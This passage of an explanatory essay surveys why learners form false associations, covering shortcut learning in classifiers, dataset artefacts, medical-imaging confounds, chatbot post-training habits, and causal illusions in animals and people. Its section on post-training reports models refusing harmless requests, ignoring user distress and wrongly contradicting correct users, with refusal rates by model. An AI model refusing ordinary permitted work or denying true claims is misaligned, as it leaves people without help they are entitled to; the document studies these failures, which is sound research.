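The conflicting examples help in two ways. They pull the incidental weight down, and because the classifier gets them wrong, they keep producing a large gradient for the core weight. If the core weight stayed at zero, the incidental contribution would stop growing at

log((1 − λ) / λ)

where λ is the share of conflicting examples. For 5% this is log 19, or about 2.94. At that point the classifier gives its answer a probability of 95%, which is exactly how often the incidental feature is right, so the majority and the minority pull on the weight equally hard.

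The core weight keeps growing, but slowly, since only a small share of the data still drives it. In this example the core feature takes about 6,000 steps to overtake the incidental one, and until then the classifier gets every conflicting example wrong. When 1% of the examples conflict, it takes roughly 40,000 steps. A developer who stopped after 1,000 steps would see 95% accuracy in the first case and 99% in the second, with little sign that anything was still changing. A large network may never reach that point, because exceptions it has memorised no longer produce the gradient that would strengthen the core feature.

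Recent theoretical work shows similar behaviour in more complex networks. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a two-layer network trained on examples whose label depends on two on-off signals. The label is positive when the signals differ and negative when they match, so neither is informative alone. A third, incidental signal agrees with the label in most examples. They proved that if conflicting examples are rare enough, the network ends up right on nearly all the examples where the third signal agrees with the label and wrong on nearly all those where it conflicts. This happens even with about as many examples as the network would need to learn the two-signal rule without the third signal. Their proof requires the share of conflicting examples to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed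 share, they ran simulations, in which the core feature can eventually overtake the incidental one, and made an idealised calculation for a single neuron, which gives the same stalling point, log((1 − λ) / λ).

How strong must the correlation be for the incidental feature to get ahead in the first place? *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for the start of training:

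βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ

Here βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the incidental and the core feature, and α is the share of examples in which the incidental feature goes with its usual label. If βˢ is 1 and βᶜ is 0.2, the condition holds when α exceeds 60%. An incidental feature that is easy enough to use can therefore gain an advantage over the core feature even if its correlation with the label is rather weak.

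### When the bias helps

A preference for simple features can help a learner avoid a shortcut, since the core feature is sometimes the simpler one. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimiser, on a task with handwritten digits and a misleading pixel. Muon learned the digit and the pixel at the same time. Gradient descent did better than Muon when the pixel was faint, because its bias kept it on the digit, but worse when the pixel was bright, because the same bias then favoured the pixel.

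The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + number of examples × bits per label that the rule leaves unexplained

Suppose the shape rule for cows and camels takes 1,000 bits more to describe than the background rule but predicts every label. The background rule is right 95% of the time, which leaves about 0.286 bits per label unexplained. The shape rule therefore gives the shorter total description after about 3,500 pictures (1,000 / 0.286). If the background rule were right 99% of the time, it would take about 12,400 pictures.

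Marty and colleagues tested this idea on coloured handwritten digits. They estimated how simple each rule was by training separate networks on data in which only one feature predicted the label, then used the results to forecast how much data a network would need before it switched to a different feature. The forecasts correlated closely with the networks' behaviour (0.976). The researchers measured each feature's simplicity separately before making the forecast, which answers the reasonable suspicion that "simple" is just a name for whatever a network happens to learn.

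In one version of the task, the pictures also carried watermarks that predicted the label better than the digit did but came in many patterns. With a moderate amount of data the networks relied on the digit, and with more they switched to the watermarks. So the bias stopped protecting the core feature once there was enough data. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that their theory treats features as strictly separate and predicts sudden switches, while real networks switch gradually and may mix features.

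### What a bias cannot supply

The evidence for convergence is good in both pigeons and networks, and accidental reward explains it less well than this view does. But a learner's tendencies can only favor patterns that it encounters. If the features conflict in half of the examples for the classifier above, the stalling point becomes log 1, which is zero, and the incidental feature gains no weight on average, even though it is still five times the size of the core feature. Similarly, when Timberlake and Lucas stopped the food for 12 sessions, the pigeons stood motionless, although they were still disposed to search for food near a hopper.

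The bias view therefore needs something else to explain why grass appeared with cows, or a digit with a car. In the experiments, the researchers arranged these pairings. Sometimes the bias may hardly be needed to explain the result, as with the surgical ink around skin lesions. A preference for simple features is also too general to explain a particular verbal habit. It doesn't explain why a chatbot would start mentioning goblins rather than otters, since neither word is obviously simpler.

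## The view that the pattern is in the training data

The third explanation is that the pattern is already in the training data. A chatbot might keep mentioning goblins, for example, because its training examples are full of them. On this view, the learner reproduces a correlation that its developers put into the data without noticing, and makes no mistake of its own. If so, researchers should find the pattern when they search the training data, and changing the data should change the habit, even when the learner stays the same.

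By 2020 researchers had found such patterns in many kinds of data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) credit Geirhos and colleagues with uniting the findings that year under the name "shortcut learning". When several rules work equally well on the data, a situation D'Amour and colleagues described as underspecification, the learner's own preference for simple features may determine which rule it adopts. The data view is better supported when the shortcut is the best rule available, or when changing the data alone removes it.

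### Two mazes out of four

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, used reinforcement learning to train two agents of the same type on different data. The agents trained in a simulated T-maze, a corridor that splits into a left and a right arm. A reward pill lay at the end of one arm, and the floor was either grass or sand, which made four combinations of floor and pill position. Agent A trained on only two of these, chosen so that each type of floor always appeared with the same pill position. Agent B trained on all four.

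In mazes like those from agent A's training, both agents reached the pill in about 99% of runs, so nobody could have told them apart by watching. The researchers then moved the pill independently of the floor. Agent B still reached it 99.6% of the time, but agent A reached it in only about half the runs, because it chose which arm of the maze to enter based on the floor.

The contingency between floor and pill position was 1 in A's training mazes and, if the four combinations were equally common, 0 in B's. The data therefore explains why B ignored the floor, but it doesn't fully explain why A relied on it, since the pill itself was just as good a guide in A's mazes. Déletang and colleagues attribute A's reliance to the floor being the more salient feature, an explanation that depends on the learner's tendencies as well as the data.

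### Sentences that give the answer away

People can also create the pattern without intending to. In natural language inference, a standard test of language understanding, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). SNLI, a widely used dataset for this task, has about 550,000 training pairs. The premises come from photo captions, and paid workers wrote the hypotheses. Workers who have to write many hypotheses fall into routines, which leave patterns in the data that researchers call annotation artefacts.

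One way to detect these patterns is to hide the premise. A model should then only be able to guess, and be right about 33.3% of the time, since the three answers are equally common. Researchers reported in 2018 that models did far better than that. Román Jaimes replicated this result in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (December 2025) by training ELECTRA-Small, a small language model, on the hypotheses alone. It was right 61.6% of the time. The same kind of model scored 89.4% when it could read both sentences, so about half of the improvement over chance was available without the premise.

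Román Jaimes also looked for the words responsible. The phrase "nobody is" occurs in 1,784 hypotheses, all of them contradictions. Of the hypotheses containing "watching tv", 94% are contradictions, compared with 93% for "at home" and 85% for "a cat". The easiest way to contradict a caption about a boy in a pool is to write that nobody is in a pool. Workers often produced true hypotheses by making the caption vaguer, so that a dog running in a field became an animal outside. They tended to produce neutral ones by adding an intention that no photo could confirm, such as practising for a competition.

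These correlations are real features of the dataset. All hypotheses containing "nobody is" are contradictions, compared with about 33% of the rest, a difference (or contingency) of roughly 0.67. Problems arise when a model that has learned this link is used on sentences by other writers.

Román Jaimes argues that 61.6% should replace 33.3% as the baseline for judging models on this task. That seems sensible, but 61.6% measures how much a model could gain from the shortcut, and a model that sees both sentences might not use it. In a second experiment, Román Jaimes took hypotheses containing the most revealing word pairs and had language models edit the premises slightly so that the right answer changed. For "The boys are outside", the edit moved two boys on a trampoline indoors. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer to both versions and could never get both right.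 The standard model got both right in 63.5% of cases, so it was clearly using the premise much of the time, even on sentences selected to mislead it. Some of the remaining failures probably came from shortcuts and others from hard premises.

### Tumours and chest X-rays

In medicine, misleading correlations can come from biology itself. Several research groups have trained models to predict a tumour's genetic features from microscope images, which would be cheaper than a molecular test. Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) examined such models across several cancer types and datasets in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*. They conclude that tumour features depend on each other so strongly in the training data that the models can't isolate any single one.

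*AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* (2026), the University of Warwick's announcement of the study, gives the example of mutations in the BRAF gene. These often occur with microsatellite instability, a form of genetic instability, so a model can learn to predict the mutation partly from signs of the instability. The prediction then becomes unreliable in patients who have one without the other. Fayyaz Minhas, who led the work, compares the models to a person who judges a restaurant by the queue outside. The queue is real evidence, but it doesn't show what happens in the kitchen. The study covered more than 8,000 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. Accuracy fell substantially within narrower groups, such as only high-grade breast cancers. For certain predictions the models scored just over 80%, while tumour grade, which pathologists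 already assess, gave about 75% by itself.

The data view depends on whether the fault lies in the data or in the models. According to Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*, one referee asked whether the result was specific to the researchers' modelling methods, and another worried that differences between groups of patients might explain the varying accuracy. The published abstract reports the effect across several modelling approaches and attributes it to dependencies in the datasets, which at least partly answers the first referee. More images from similar patients would not help much, because the same features would occur together in those patients too.

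Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, ran a counterfactual test using software that adds a single abnormality, such as fluid in the lungs or a lung mass, to a normal chest X-ray. In all four existing models they tested, adding one finding changed the predictions for every other condition. Adding fluid in the lungs, for example, changed the predicted probability of a hernia. Of two models from the same family, the one trained on X-rays from many sources reacted more strongly to irrelevant findings than the one trained on a single source, so training on more varied data did not prevent the problem. Some of the changed predictions may have been correct, however, because the software often enlarged the heart when the researchers had asked only for a different finding.

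### Chunky post-training

All these models had a narrow task with a right answer. A chatbot has to choose between many kinds of behaviour, such as writing code, refusing, consoling or correcting the user. Its developers teach most of these after the initial training on general text, using many separate datasets, each with its own aim. Murray and colleagues call this chunky post-training. The examples in each chunk of data teach a behaviour, but they also share a style, format or vocabulary unrelated to it. The model may then learn to produce the behaviour whenever those features appear.

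Murray and colleagues contrast refusal training with classic cases such as telling cows from camels, where everybody agrees which feature should decide the answer. A dataset of refusals shows that a model should sometimes refuse, but seldom shows where refusing should stop, so incidental features of the examples can determine much of the boundary.

They built two tools, one to find inappropriate behaviour in a finished model and another to trace it to the training data. The first, called SURF, needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose data and weights are secret. It begins with a written description of the behaviour to look for, such as contradicting a user who is right, and then repeats four steps:

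1. A program draws up to five attributes from a large pool. An attribute is a short description of a prompt, for instance that it restricts the format of the answer or concerns a technical subject.
2. A language model writes a prompt that has all the attributes drawn. Each round usually produces 360 prompts.
3. The model under test answers them, and another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the description. A score above 70 indicates a failure that a user would plainly find unwarranted.
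4. The program keeps the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far. It gives each attribute a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that contain it, and draws attributes in the next round according to these weights.

Suppose the program has kept three prompts, with scores of 90, 80 and 40. If "uses financial terms" appears in the first two and "is in Russian" only in the third, their weights are the summed scores, 170 and 40. The next round will draw the financial attribute about four times as often, and more of its prompts will resemble the ones that succeeded. Scores usually level off after 5 to 15 rounds. Because each search tends to settle on its own kind of prompt, the researchers typically ran 15 searches in parallel.

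### What the search found

The search found some odd exchanges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to help with an ordinary programming request about invoices and vouchers, warning that it was probably illegal. GPT-5.1 received a short list of things to do in different weather, with no question, and replied with Python code. When a user wrote that they had accidentally locked their son in a room, Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as an amusing riddle and replied that the boy was a donkey.

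For each model and each of five behaviours, Murray and colleagues then worked out what share of the search's 75 final prompts had produced a violation:

| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Ignoring the user's distress or other needs | Wrongly contradicting the user | Needless code | Needless mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 12% | 52% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 91% | 39% | 15% | 0% |
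| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 39% | 9% | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 63% | 23% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 88% | 12% | 12% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 60% | 13% | 4% | 24% |
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 100% | 85% | 47% | 13% |

These rates are for prompts that the search selected because they seemed to cause failures, not for ordinary use. Claude Haiku 4.5 has 100% for refusals because the search ended with 75 harmless requests that it refused, but users might run into such a refusal every day or hardly ever. Low rates need the same caution, since GPT-5.1 has 0% for needless code but answered the weather list in Python.

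Comparing models is also risky because the pool of attributes came from the training prompts of Tülu 3, the last model in the table. The search may therefore have been better at finding Tülu 3's weaknesses than the other models', and Tülu 3 does have the highest rate in three of the five columns. Murray and colleagues suggest that contradictions and refusals do worst because they conflict directly with being helpful. The refusal rates support this, averaging 73% across the seven models, but wrong contradictions average only 33%, well below the 65% for ignoring the user's needs.

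The tests also left out the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company normally places before a conversation. When Murray and colleagues added Anthropic's published system prompts to the Claude models, the failures became much rarer but didn't disappear. People using the Claude app would therefore presumably see fewer failures than the table shows.

For commercial models, the search can show that a habit exists but not where it came from. Murray and colleagues returned to Claude Haiku 4.5's denial of simple sums and asked the model about 2+5=7 in dozens of wordings, 20 times each. It always denied the sum when they asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never when they asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?". They could find no rule that explained the differences. The explanation may well be in the training data, which Anthropic hasn't published.

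### Tracing a habit to its examples

The research institute Ai2, by contrast, released all of Tülu 3's training data, including about 940,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning. The second tool, TURF, searches these examples for the source of a failure.

In a preparation step that runs once, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every training answer. The program turns each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists, and sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups. For example, "informal tone" and "casual register" end up in the same group.

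One language model describes the faulty answer without being told what is wrong with it. A second model, which is told, picks out the descriptions most responsible for the fault. Murray and colleagues split the work because a single model tended to produce only a statement that the answer had not followed instructions, which is useless for a search. The program then finds the 1,000 descriptions of training answers closest to the fault and counts how many of their prompts belong to each group. The attribute of the failing prompt whose group has the highest count is the likely trigger.

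One test prompt asked for an explanation of the mergesort algorithm in ten words or fewer, without code. The model replied at length, with code. Of the 1,000 closest matches in the training data, 847 had prompts that mentioned a programming concept and 3 had prompts in Korean, so the programming concept was the more likely trigger.

These counts are fairly rough evidence of a correlation, because the method doesn't correct for how common an attribute is in the whole dataset. If most training prompts were polite, politeness would score highly for nearly every fault. The counts are most useful as suggestions about where to look.

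### What Tülu 3 learned from its data

The examples make some of the suggestions convincing. Tülu 3 tends to answer in code when a prompt uses very formal language. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single set of coding problems. TURF's count for formal vocabulary was 831 out of 1,000.

A habit can also come from very little data. Only 220 of the 940,000 training examples teach Tülu 3 who made it, yet they were enough for it to claim at times that Ai2 had made other companies' models. TURF counted 212 matches in this case, close to the maximum possible with so few examples. The model also learned to refuse harmless questions about the iPhone 13. A plain keyword search found several training examples that refuse to give technical details of that phone, apparently to protect confidential information.

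Another habit made Tülu 3 worse at mathematics. One set of mathematics problems makes up 6.8% of its fine-tuning data. In this set, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets, and 65% of the answers use sympy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when it imitates these answers it has to invent the output. Murray and colleagues added LaTeX markup to questions from a different collection without changing their content. The model's use of sympy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the invented results were often wrong.

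The habit survived the later stages of training, which included reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. Murray and colleagues found this surprising, since a habit that leads to wrong answers should have lost reward. Other habits they followed through these stages sometimes grew stronger and sometimes weaker, in no pattern they could predict. None of the habits disappeared entirely.

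They also changed the format of 1,500 logic questions in a similar way. Part of Tülu 3's training data teaches it to extract facts from a text and answer only yes or no, and those prompts share certain headings and stock phrases. When they added the same headings to the logic questions, Tülu 3's answers were 70% shorter on average and often included no reasoning, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, hardly changed, so it is unlikely that the headings simply made the questions harder.

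### Changing the data

To establish a cause, Murray and colleagues altered the examples and trained the model again. They began with Tülu 3's harmless habit of ending its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples fit this pattern, and the phrase follows 93% of the problems whose parts are numbered 1 and 2. When the researchers deleted the phrase from every example, the retrained model never used it, so the habit can't have come from the earlier training on general text. When they deleted it from only some examples, the model used it at rates in between, having learned roughly how often it should appear.

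The other experiment dealt with false statements. Tülu 3's training data includes about 11,000 prompts that train it to push back when a user is mistaken. About 250 of these are questions about when someone invented something they didn't invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, each paired with an answer denying that the person invented it. After this training, Tülu 3 also denied true claims in questions with the same format. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he hadn't.

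Every question of this form in those 250 examples was false, so the examples fit both the intended rule, "deny it if it is false", and the shortcut "deny it if the question has this form". The researchers trained a series of models, varying the number of these denials and the number of correctly answered questions about true inventions. Removing denials reduced the false denials of true facts, and so did adding true examples. Every version still rejected false claims over 90% of the time, which suggests that the 250 examples did little to teach the model to reject them.

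The habit depended on the rest of the data as well as the 250 examples. When the researchers left out the set of 11,000 prompts and varied only the invention questions, the model contradicted users less in general. A developer who checked each dataset separately could therefore miss their combined effect.

The learned trigger could be surprisingly exact. The model denied true facts less often when the researchers put other exchanges before the invention question, even if those exchanges were themselves denials, which one would expect to encourage more denials. Murray and colleagues think the model had learned to deny when a question of this form arrives on its own, as it always did in training, and that any earlier conversation made the input less like the training data.

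### The same data, different learners

Models trained on the same examples often pick up different habits, so the pattern in the data can't be the whole explanation. Ravuru and Srivastava tested this with BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, trained on MNLI, another dataset for language inference. They used a language model to generate possible shortcuts, written as small programs that return true or false for a given text, and kept those that were linked with one of the answers in two separate portions of the data. Then they edited a sample of texts to remove each pattern without changing the right answer, and measured how much the model's prediction changed.

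Of the ten patterns that passed the statistical checks, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Three patterns linked with contradiction affected BERT but had no detectable effect on RoBERTa. The results were the same in three runs with different random seeds, so random variation between runs can't explain them.

Neither model used the tenth pattern, in which the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no", even though the odds of a contradiction were about ten times higher when it was present. A strong correlation in the dataset evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will use it.

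The data view can reasonably explain the difference between BERT and RoBERTa, because RoBERTa was pretrained on far more text and the two models were trained on the same data only in the final stage. But the view becomes very hard to refute if any difference between learners can be attributed to earlier training data. It also doesn't explain why the networks used the digit and ignored the photograph when both predicted the label perfectly, since the data favoured neither.

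Learners don't always disagree. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated their test on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, and both models relied on all ten patterns, six of which involved words for groups of people. The count of ten is probably slightly too high, because the edits often removed several patterns at once. When the researchers removed them one at a time, BERT's reliance on one of the ten was no longer clear. Even so, the results suggest that some correlations are useful enough for very different learners to adopt, while reliance on others depends on the learner.

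### Habits that no dataset contains

Murray and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their tracing. They looked only at single questions and answers, although longer conversations offer many more chances for a habit to appear. They traced habits only to the fine-tuning examples, and their retraining experiments did not include the full course of reinforcement learning that a commercial model goes through.

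That last gap is the most serious for this view. In fine-tuning, the answers a model learns to imitate exist before training starts, so someone can search them for goblins or "elucidate". Reinforcement learning has no such text to search, and a phrase can become common even if it appears in none of the examples.

The pattern might then lie in the human preferences behind the scores, which researchers can search. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first part of their method on RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models. In one subset, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned length, formatting and similar features instead of particular words, and they were mostly associated with rejected answers. In the mathematics subset, a teacherly opening was a better predictor of the preferred answer than correctness was. The researchers did not test whether any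 reward model had learned these patterns, or whether a chatbot trained on its scores would adopt them.

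## The view that false associations are a price worth paying

Accidental reward, a learner's own tendencies and patterns in the data can each explain how a false association begins, but not why natural selection would preserve, or a developer would accept, learners that form so many. The fourth explanation is that tolerating these errors lets a learner detect more real associations. A learner has to act on incomplete evidence, and it could avoid false associations altogether only by ignoring weak evidence, which would make it miss many real ones as well. If missing a real association does far more harm than acting on a false one, a learner that is often wrong can do better than a cautious one.

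### When to flee from a noise

Foster and Kokko (2008), in *The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour*, worked out when natural selection favours treating two events as cause and effect. Their condition is a simple inequality. Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass, which sometimes means that a predator is coming. Let p be the probability that a predator follows the rustle, c the cost of fleeing, and b the benefit of having fled when there is a predator. Selection favours fleeing from the sound when

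p × b > c

In this form, the inequality assumes that fleeing always works, that the animal loses the same amount by fleeing whether or not a predator comes, and that it can't tell a dangerous rustle from a harmless one. Losses and benefits have to be in the same units, ultimately surviving offspring, and p has to stay steady long enough for selection to adjust the behaviour to it.

Suppose fleeing from a rustle does an animal 1 unit of harm and being caught does 100. Fleeing is then the better choice whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1%. If the chance is 2%, an animal that always flees suffers 100 units of harm over 100 rustles, while one that always stays suffers 200 on average. The first animal does better, although about 98 of its 100 flights are unnecessary and an observer would probably call it superstitious.

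False alarms are most common when the chance of danger is just above the 1% threshold for fleeing. Below that threshold the animal never flees, so it has no false alarms, and when the chance is 90% only one flight in ten is unnecessary. Foster and Kokko likewise expected mistakes to be most common where the real association is weak to moderate.

They also extended the model to several events, and found that selection can favour associating events that are never causally related if the animal can't assign a separate probability to each pair. Suppose a predator follows 4% of rustles in the grass and never follows a rustle in the trees, but the animal can't tell the two sounds apart. If the two sounds are equally common, the average danger is 2%, and the animal should flee from both. If rustles in the trees become five times as common as rustles in the grass, the average falls to about 0.7%,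 and it should flee from neither. In the first case, the animal falsely associates rustles in the trees with predators, but is still better off than if it ignored the sound.

Error management theory generalises the idea. When two kinds of error do different amounts of harm, a decision-maker should lean towards the less harmful kind. Autzen (2017) showed in *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution* that comparing the harms is not enough. He imagined two predator detectors, one that raises more false alarms and one that misses more predators. He assigned a value of 1 to a correct response, 0.5 to a false alarm and 0.1 to a missed predator.

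| | Cautious detector | Jumpy detector |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms when there is no predator | 5% | 10% |
| Missed predators | 10% | 5% |
| Average payoff if a predator is there half the time | 0.943 | 0.953 |
| Average payoff if a predator is there 1% of the time | 0.974 | 0.950 |

Misses are the worse error in both scenarios, but the jumpy detector does better only when predators are common. With these payoffs, the two detectors do equally well when a predator is present about 36% of the time. If a miss did 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, as in the earlier example, that figure would be 1%. An argument that a false association is worth accepting therefore has to include how often the danger occurs as well as how much harm each error does, and people who make the argument informally often mention only the harm.

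### Seeing causes where there are none

Psychologists call it an illusion of causality when people judge that one event causes another although the two are unrelated. In the usual experiment, participants see a series of cases, often patients who did or did not take a drug, and learn whether each one recovered. At the end they rate how effective the drug was. García-Arch, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia (2024), in *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions*, give a set of 48 cases that typically produces a strong illusion:

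| | Outcome occurs | Outcome does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cause present | 27 | 9 |
| Possible cause absent | 9 | 3 |

In an earlier experiment, the outcome occurred in 27 of 36 cases with the possible cause and in 9 of 12 cases without it. Both rates are 75%, so the contingency is zero, but 87% of participants rated the relationship at 50 or more on a scale from 0 to 100. Only 3% gave the correct rating of zero.

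The illusion grows when the outcome is frequent, which is called outcome-density bias. Moreno-Fernández, Blanco and Matute (2017), in *Causal illusions in children when the outcome is frequent*, tested it on 28 children aged seven and eight, who acted as judges in a planting contest. Each child watched two cartoon farmers for 24 days each. Each farmer planted on half of those days and looked on for the other half. Plants came up on 20 days for one farmer and 4 for the other, but planting made no difference because they came up equally often on the days without it. The children rated how good each farmer was at planting by giving him up to seven stars. The median was 7 for the farmer with many plants and 4 for the one with few, and every child gave the first farmer the trophy.

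The children might have rewarded the farmer whose field had more plants without thinking about what made the plants grow. Moreno-Fernández and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 19 younger children, who judged whether a powder and a liquid helped plants to grow. The median ratings were again 7 and 4 stars, and 95% of the children preferred the product that had been paired with frequent growth. Young children may give stars generously, so a rating of 4 for a useless product is weak evidence of an illusion by itself. The difference between the two ratings is better evidence, because generosity would have raised both.

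Frequent causes have a similar effect. *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory and the real world* (Chow, Colagiuri and Livesey, 2019) describes an experiment with two fictitious drugs, only one of which had side effects. Participants gave the drug without side effects more often, and the more often they gave a drug, the more effective they thought it was. Chow and colleagues point out that this can become a cycle, because people also prefer treatments they believe in. When people take a harmless remedy for an illness that usually clears up by itself, such as a cold, both the cause and the outcome are frequent. Americans spent about $30.2 billion of their own money on complementary and alternative medicine in 2012, though not all of it went on useless treatments.

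Foster and Kokko's inequality has to be modified before it applies to these experiments. An animal that hears a rustle needs to know only how often danger follows, since fleeing protects it whatever made the noise, but a patient deciding whether to take a pill needs to know how much more often people recover with it than without it. If the true difference is zero, even a small drawback is enough reason not to take the pill, however valuable recovery may be.

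The participants don't know the true difference, though, and 48 cases are too few to estimate it precisely. The standard error of the difference between the two recovery rates in the table is about 0.14, so a drug that raised recovery by 20 percentage points could easily produce the same figures. Someone who kept taking a cheap and safe pill after seeing them would not be making an obvious mistake. Rating its effectiveness at 50 or more out of 100 is harder to defend. The view that false associations are worth tolerating can excuse acting as if the pill worked, but it doesn't excuse being confident that it works.

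### Poor discrimination or a readiness to say "cause"

To separate these possibilities, some researchers use signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed to study how observers detect a faint signal in noise. Here the signal is a real causal relation. A person's answer depends on their sensitivity, which is how well they can tell cases with a signal from cases without one, and their criterion, which is how much evidence they require before they say "yes". Two people with the same sensitivity can give very different answers if one has a lower criterion.

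Allan, Hannah and colleagues (2008), in *The Psychophysics of Contingency Assessment*, give the example of a possible shrimp allergy. Someone who wrongly decides that he is allergic gives up a food he likes, but if he wrongly decides that he isn't, he may become seriously ill. He can reasonably lower his criterion and suspect the shrimp on thin evidence, and doing so doesn't mean that he is bad at judging the evidence.

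An ordinary rating, such as the children's stars, mixes sensitivity with the criterion. Allan and colleagues instead showed people rapid streams of squares and circles and asked whether the link between the two shapes was strong or weak. In the first experiment, each stream had 60 frames and lasted about 12 seconds, and the contingency ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Across the experiments, making the outcome more frequent moved the criterion but had little effect on sensitivity. Attaching payoffs to the answers also moved the criterion. There were very few participants (four in the first experiment), but each judged 2,200 streams. *Signal detection analysis of contingency assessment* reports that frequent cues also affect the criterion, while other changes to the task affect sensitivity.

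In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Peter Killeen, a lit key sometimes went out because a pigeon had pecked it and sometimes went out regardless. The bird then pecked one of two side keys, which in effect meant "I did it" or "I didn't do it". *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, 2023) reports that the birds were right in 80% to 90% of trials and favoured whichever answer earned more food when correct. If pigeons can tell their own effects from coincidences this well, Skinner's birds may have been less confused than his account implies.

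Gomes-Ng and colleagues repeated the experiment with six pigeons. The birds judged whether they had caused the event most accurately when it was a key going out and least accurately when it was a delivery of food. Food was also the event in Skinner's experiment, so poor discrimination may have contributed to his results after all. The six birds had no general bias towards answering "I did it". They favoured that answer only when it was on the side of the cage they already preferred.

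The same researchers then ran a version with 371 students (Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, 2024, *When is a causal illusion an illusion?*). Students could click on a yellow circle, after which they gained 10 points, lost 10 points or saw no change. In half of the trials the click caused the outcome, and in the other half the outcome would have happened anyway. The students then said whether they had caused it. By the second half of the session they were correct about 80% of the time, but they were biased towards saying they had caused the outcome, most of all after a gain.

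The scoring in the experiment does not easily explain this lean. Each correct answer earned 10 points and each wrong one lost 10, whichever way the student answered, and the two kinds of trial were equally common, so the students would have gained nothing by favouring one answer. They may have brought the habit from situations where it did help, as the view that false associations are worth tolerating would suggest. However, two details fit that view poorly. We might expect a learner built to avoid disasters to look hardest for its own part in losses, but the lean was strongest after gains. People also have most reason to fall back on a default answer when they find the evidence hard to read, yet the lean was stronger among the better performers. The second detail may mean little, since some of the weaker performers had perhaps stopped trying.

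Coincidence also mattered. Students who clicked in more of the trials where clicking did nothing were more often wrong about those trials (the correlation between clicking and accuracy was about −0.65). Both a low criterion and poor discrimination therefore seem to contribute to illusions of causality. The view that false associations are worth accepting directly predicts only the low criterion, and its best support is that the criterion shifts when researchers change the payoffs. The distinction also matters for courses that teach people to avoid causal illusions, because these might improve people's judgement or only make them more reluctant to say "cause".

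### When the background is the better clue

For a classifier, the equivalent choice is between a core feature that is sometimes unclear and an incidental feature that is usually right. Suppose the cows and camels are often far away or half hidden, so shape identifies the animal correctly only 75% of the time, while the background does so 95% of the time. Suppose also that the two clues fail independently for each animal, so a cow on sand is as easy to recognise by shape as a cow on grass. In 400 pictures, half of them of cows, the expected results would be as follows.

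| | Shape is right | Shape is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Background is right | 285 | 95 |
| Background is wrong | 15 | 5 |

The animal and the background suggest different answers in 110 pictures, and the background is right in 95 of these (86%), so the best rule follows the background whenever the two conflict. When they agree, following either gives the same answer, so the best rule always gives the same answers as one that ignores the animal. A perfect learner with unlimited data, no preference for simple features and no accidents in its training would still answer "cow" whenever the background is grass.

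Now suppose someone uses the classifier at a zoo, where the ground in an enclosure has nothing to do with the animal in it. The background rule scores 50% there, and shape still scores 75%. If q is the share of pictures that come from the zoo, the two rules do equally well when

0.95 × (1 − q) + 0.50 × q = 0.75

which gives q = 0.20 / 0.45, or about 44%. Until nearly half of the pictures come from the changed setting, following the background pays. The advantage is much less secure if the background becomes misleading instead of uninformative. In a zoo that kept 95% of its cows on sand and 95% of its camels on grass, the background rule would score 5%, and the break-even share would be about 22%.

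The harm done by each mistake also matters, as it did for the animal in the grass. If a mistake at the zoo did ten times as much harm as a mistake elsewhere, the shape rule would be the better choice once zoo pictures made up more than about 7% of the total. Ordinary training minimises average loss on the training pictures, which amounts to assuming that q is zero and that all mistakes do equal harm. The resulting rule may be a good choice, but only if the training pictures resemble the ones that people will later give it.

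This argument also holds only if shape is an imperfect clue. In the earlier table of cows and camels, a rule based on shape could get every picture right, while a rule based on the background got 5% wrong. A defender could reply that shape takes more data to learn, and that a quickly learned rule that is right 95% of the time has some value in the meantime. That seems right for an animal that has to survive while it learns, but it is less convincing for a classifier whose developer can wait until training is finished.

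### Who pays, and for which association

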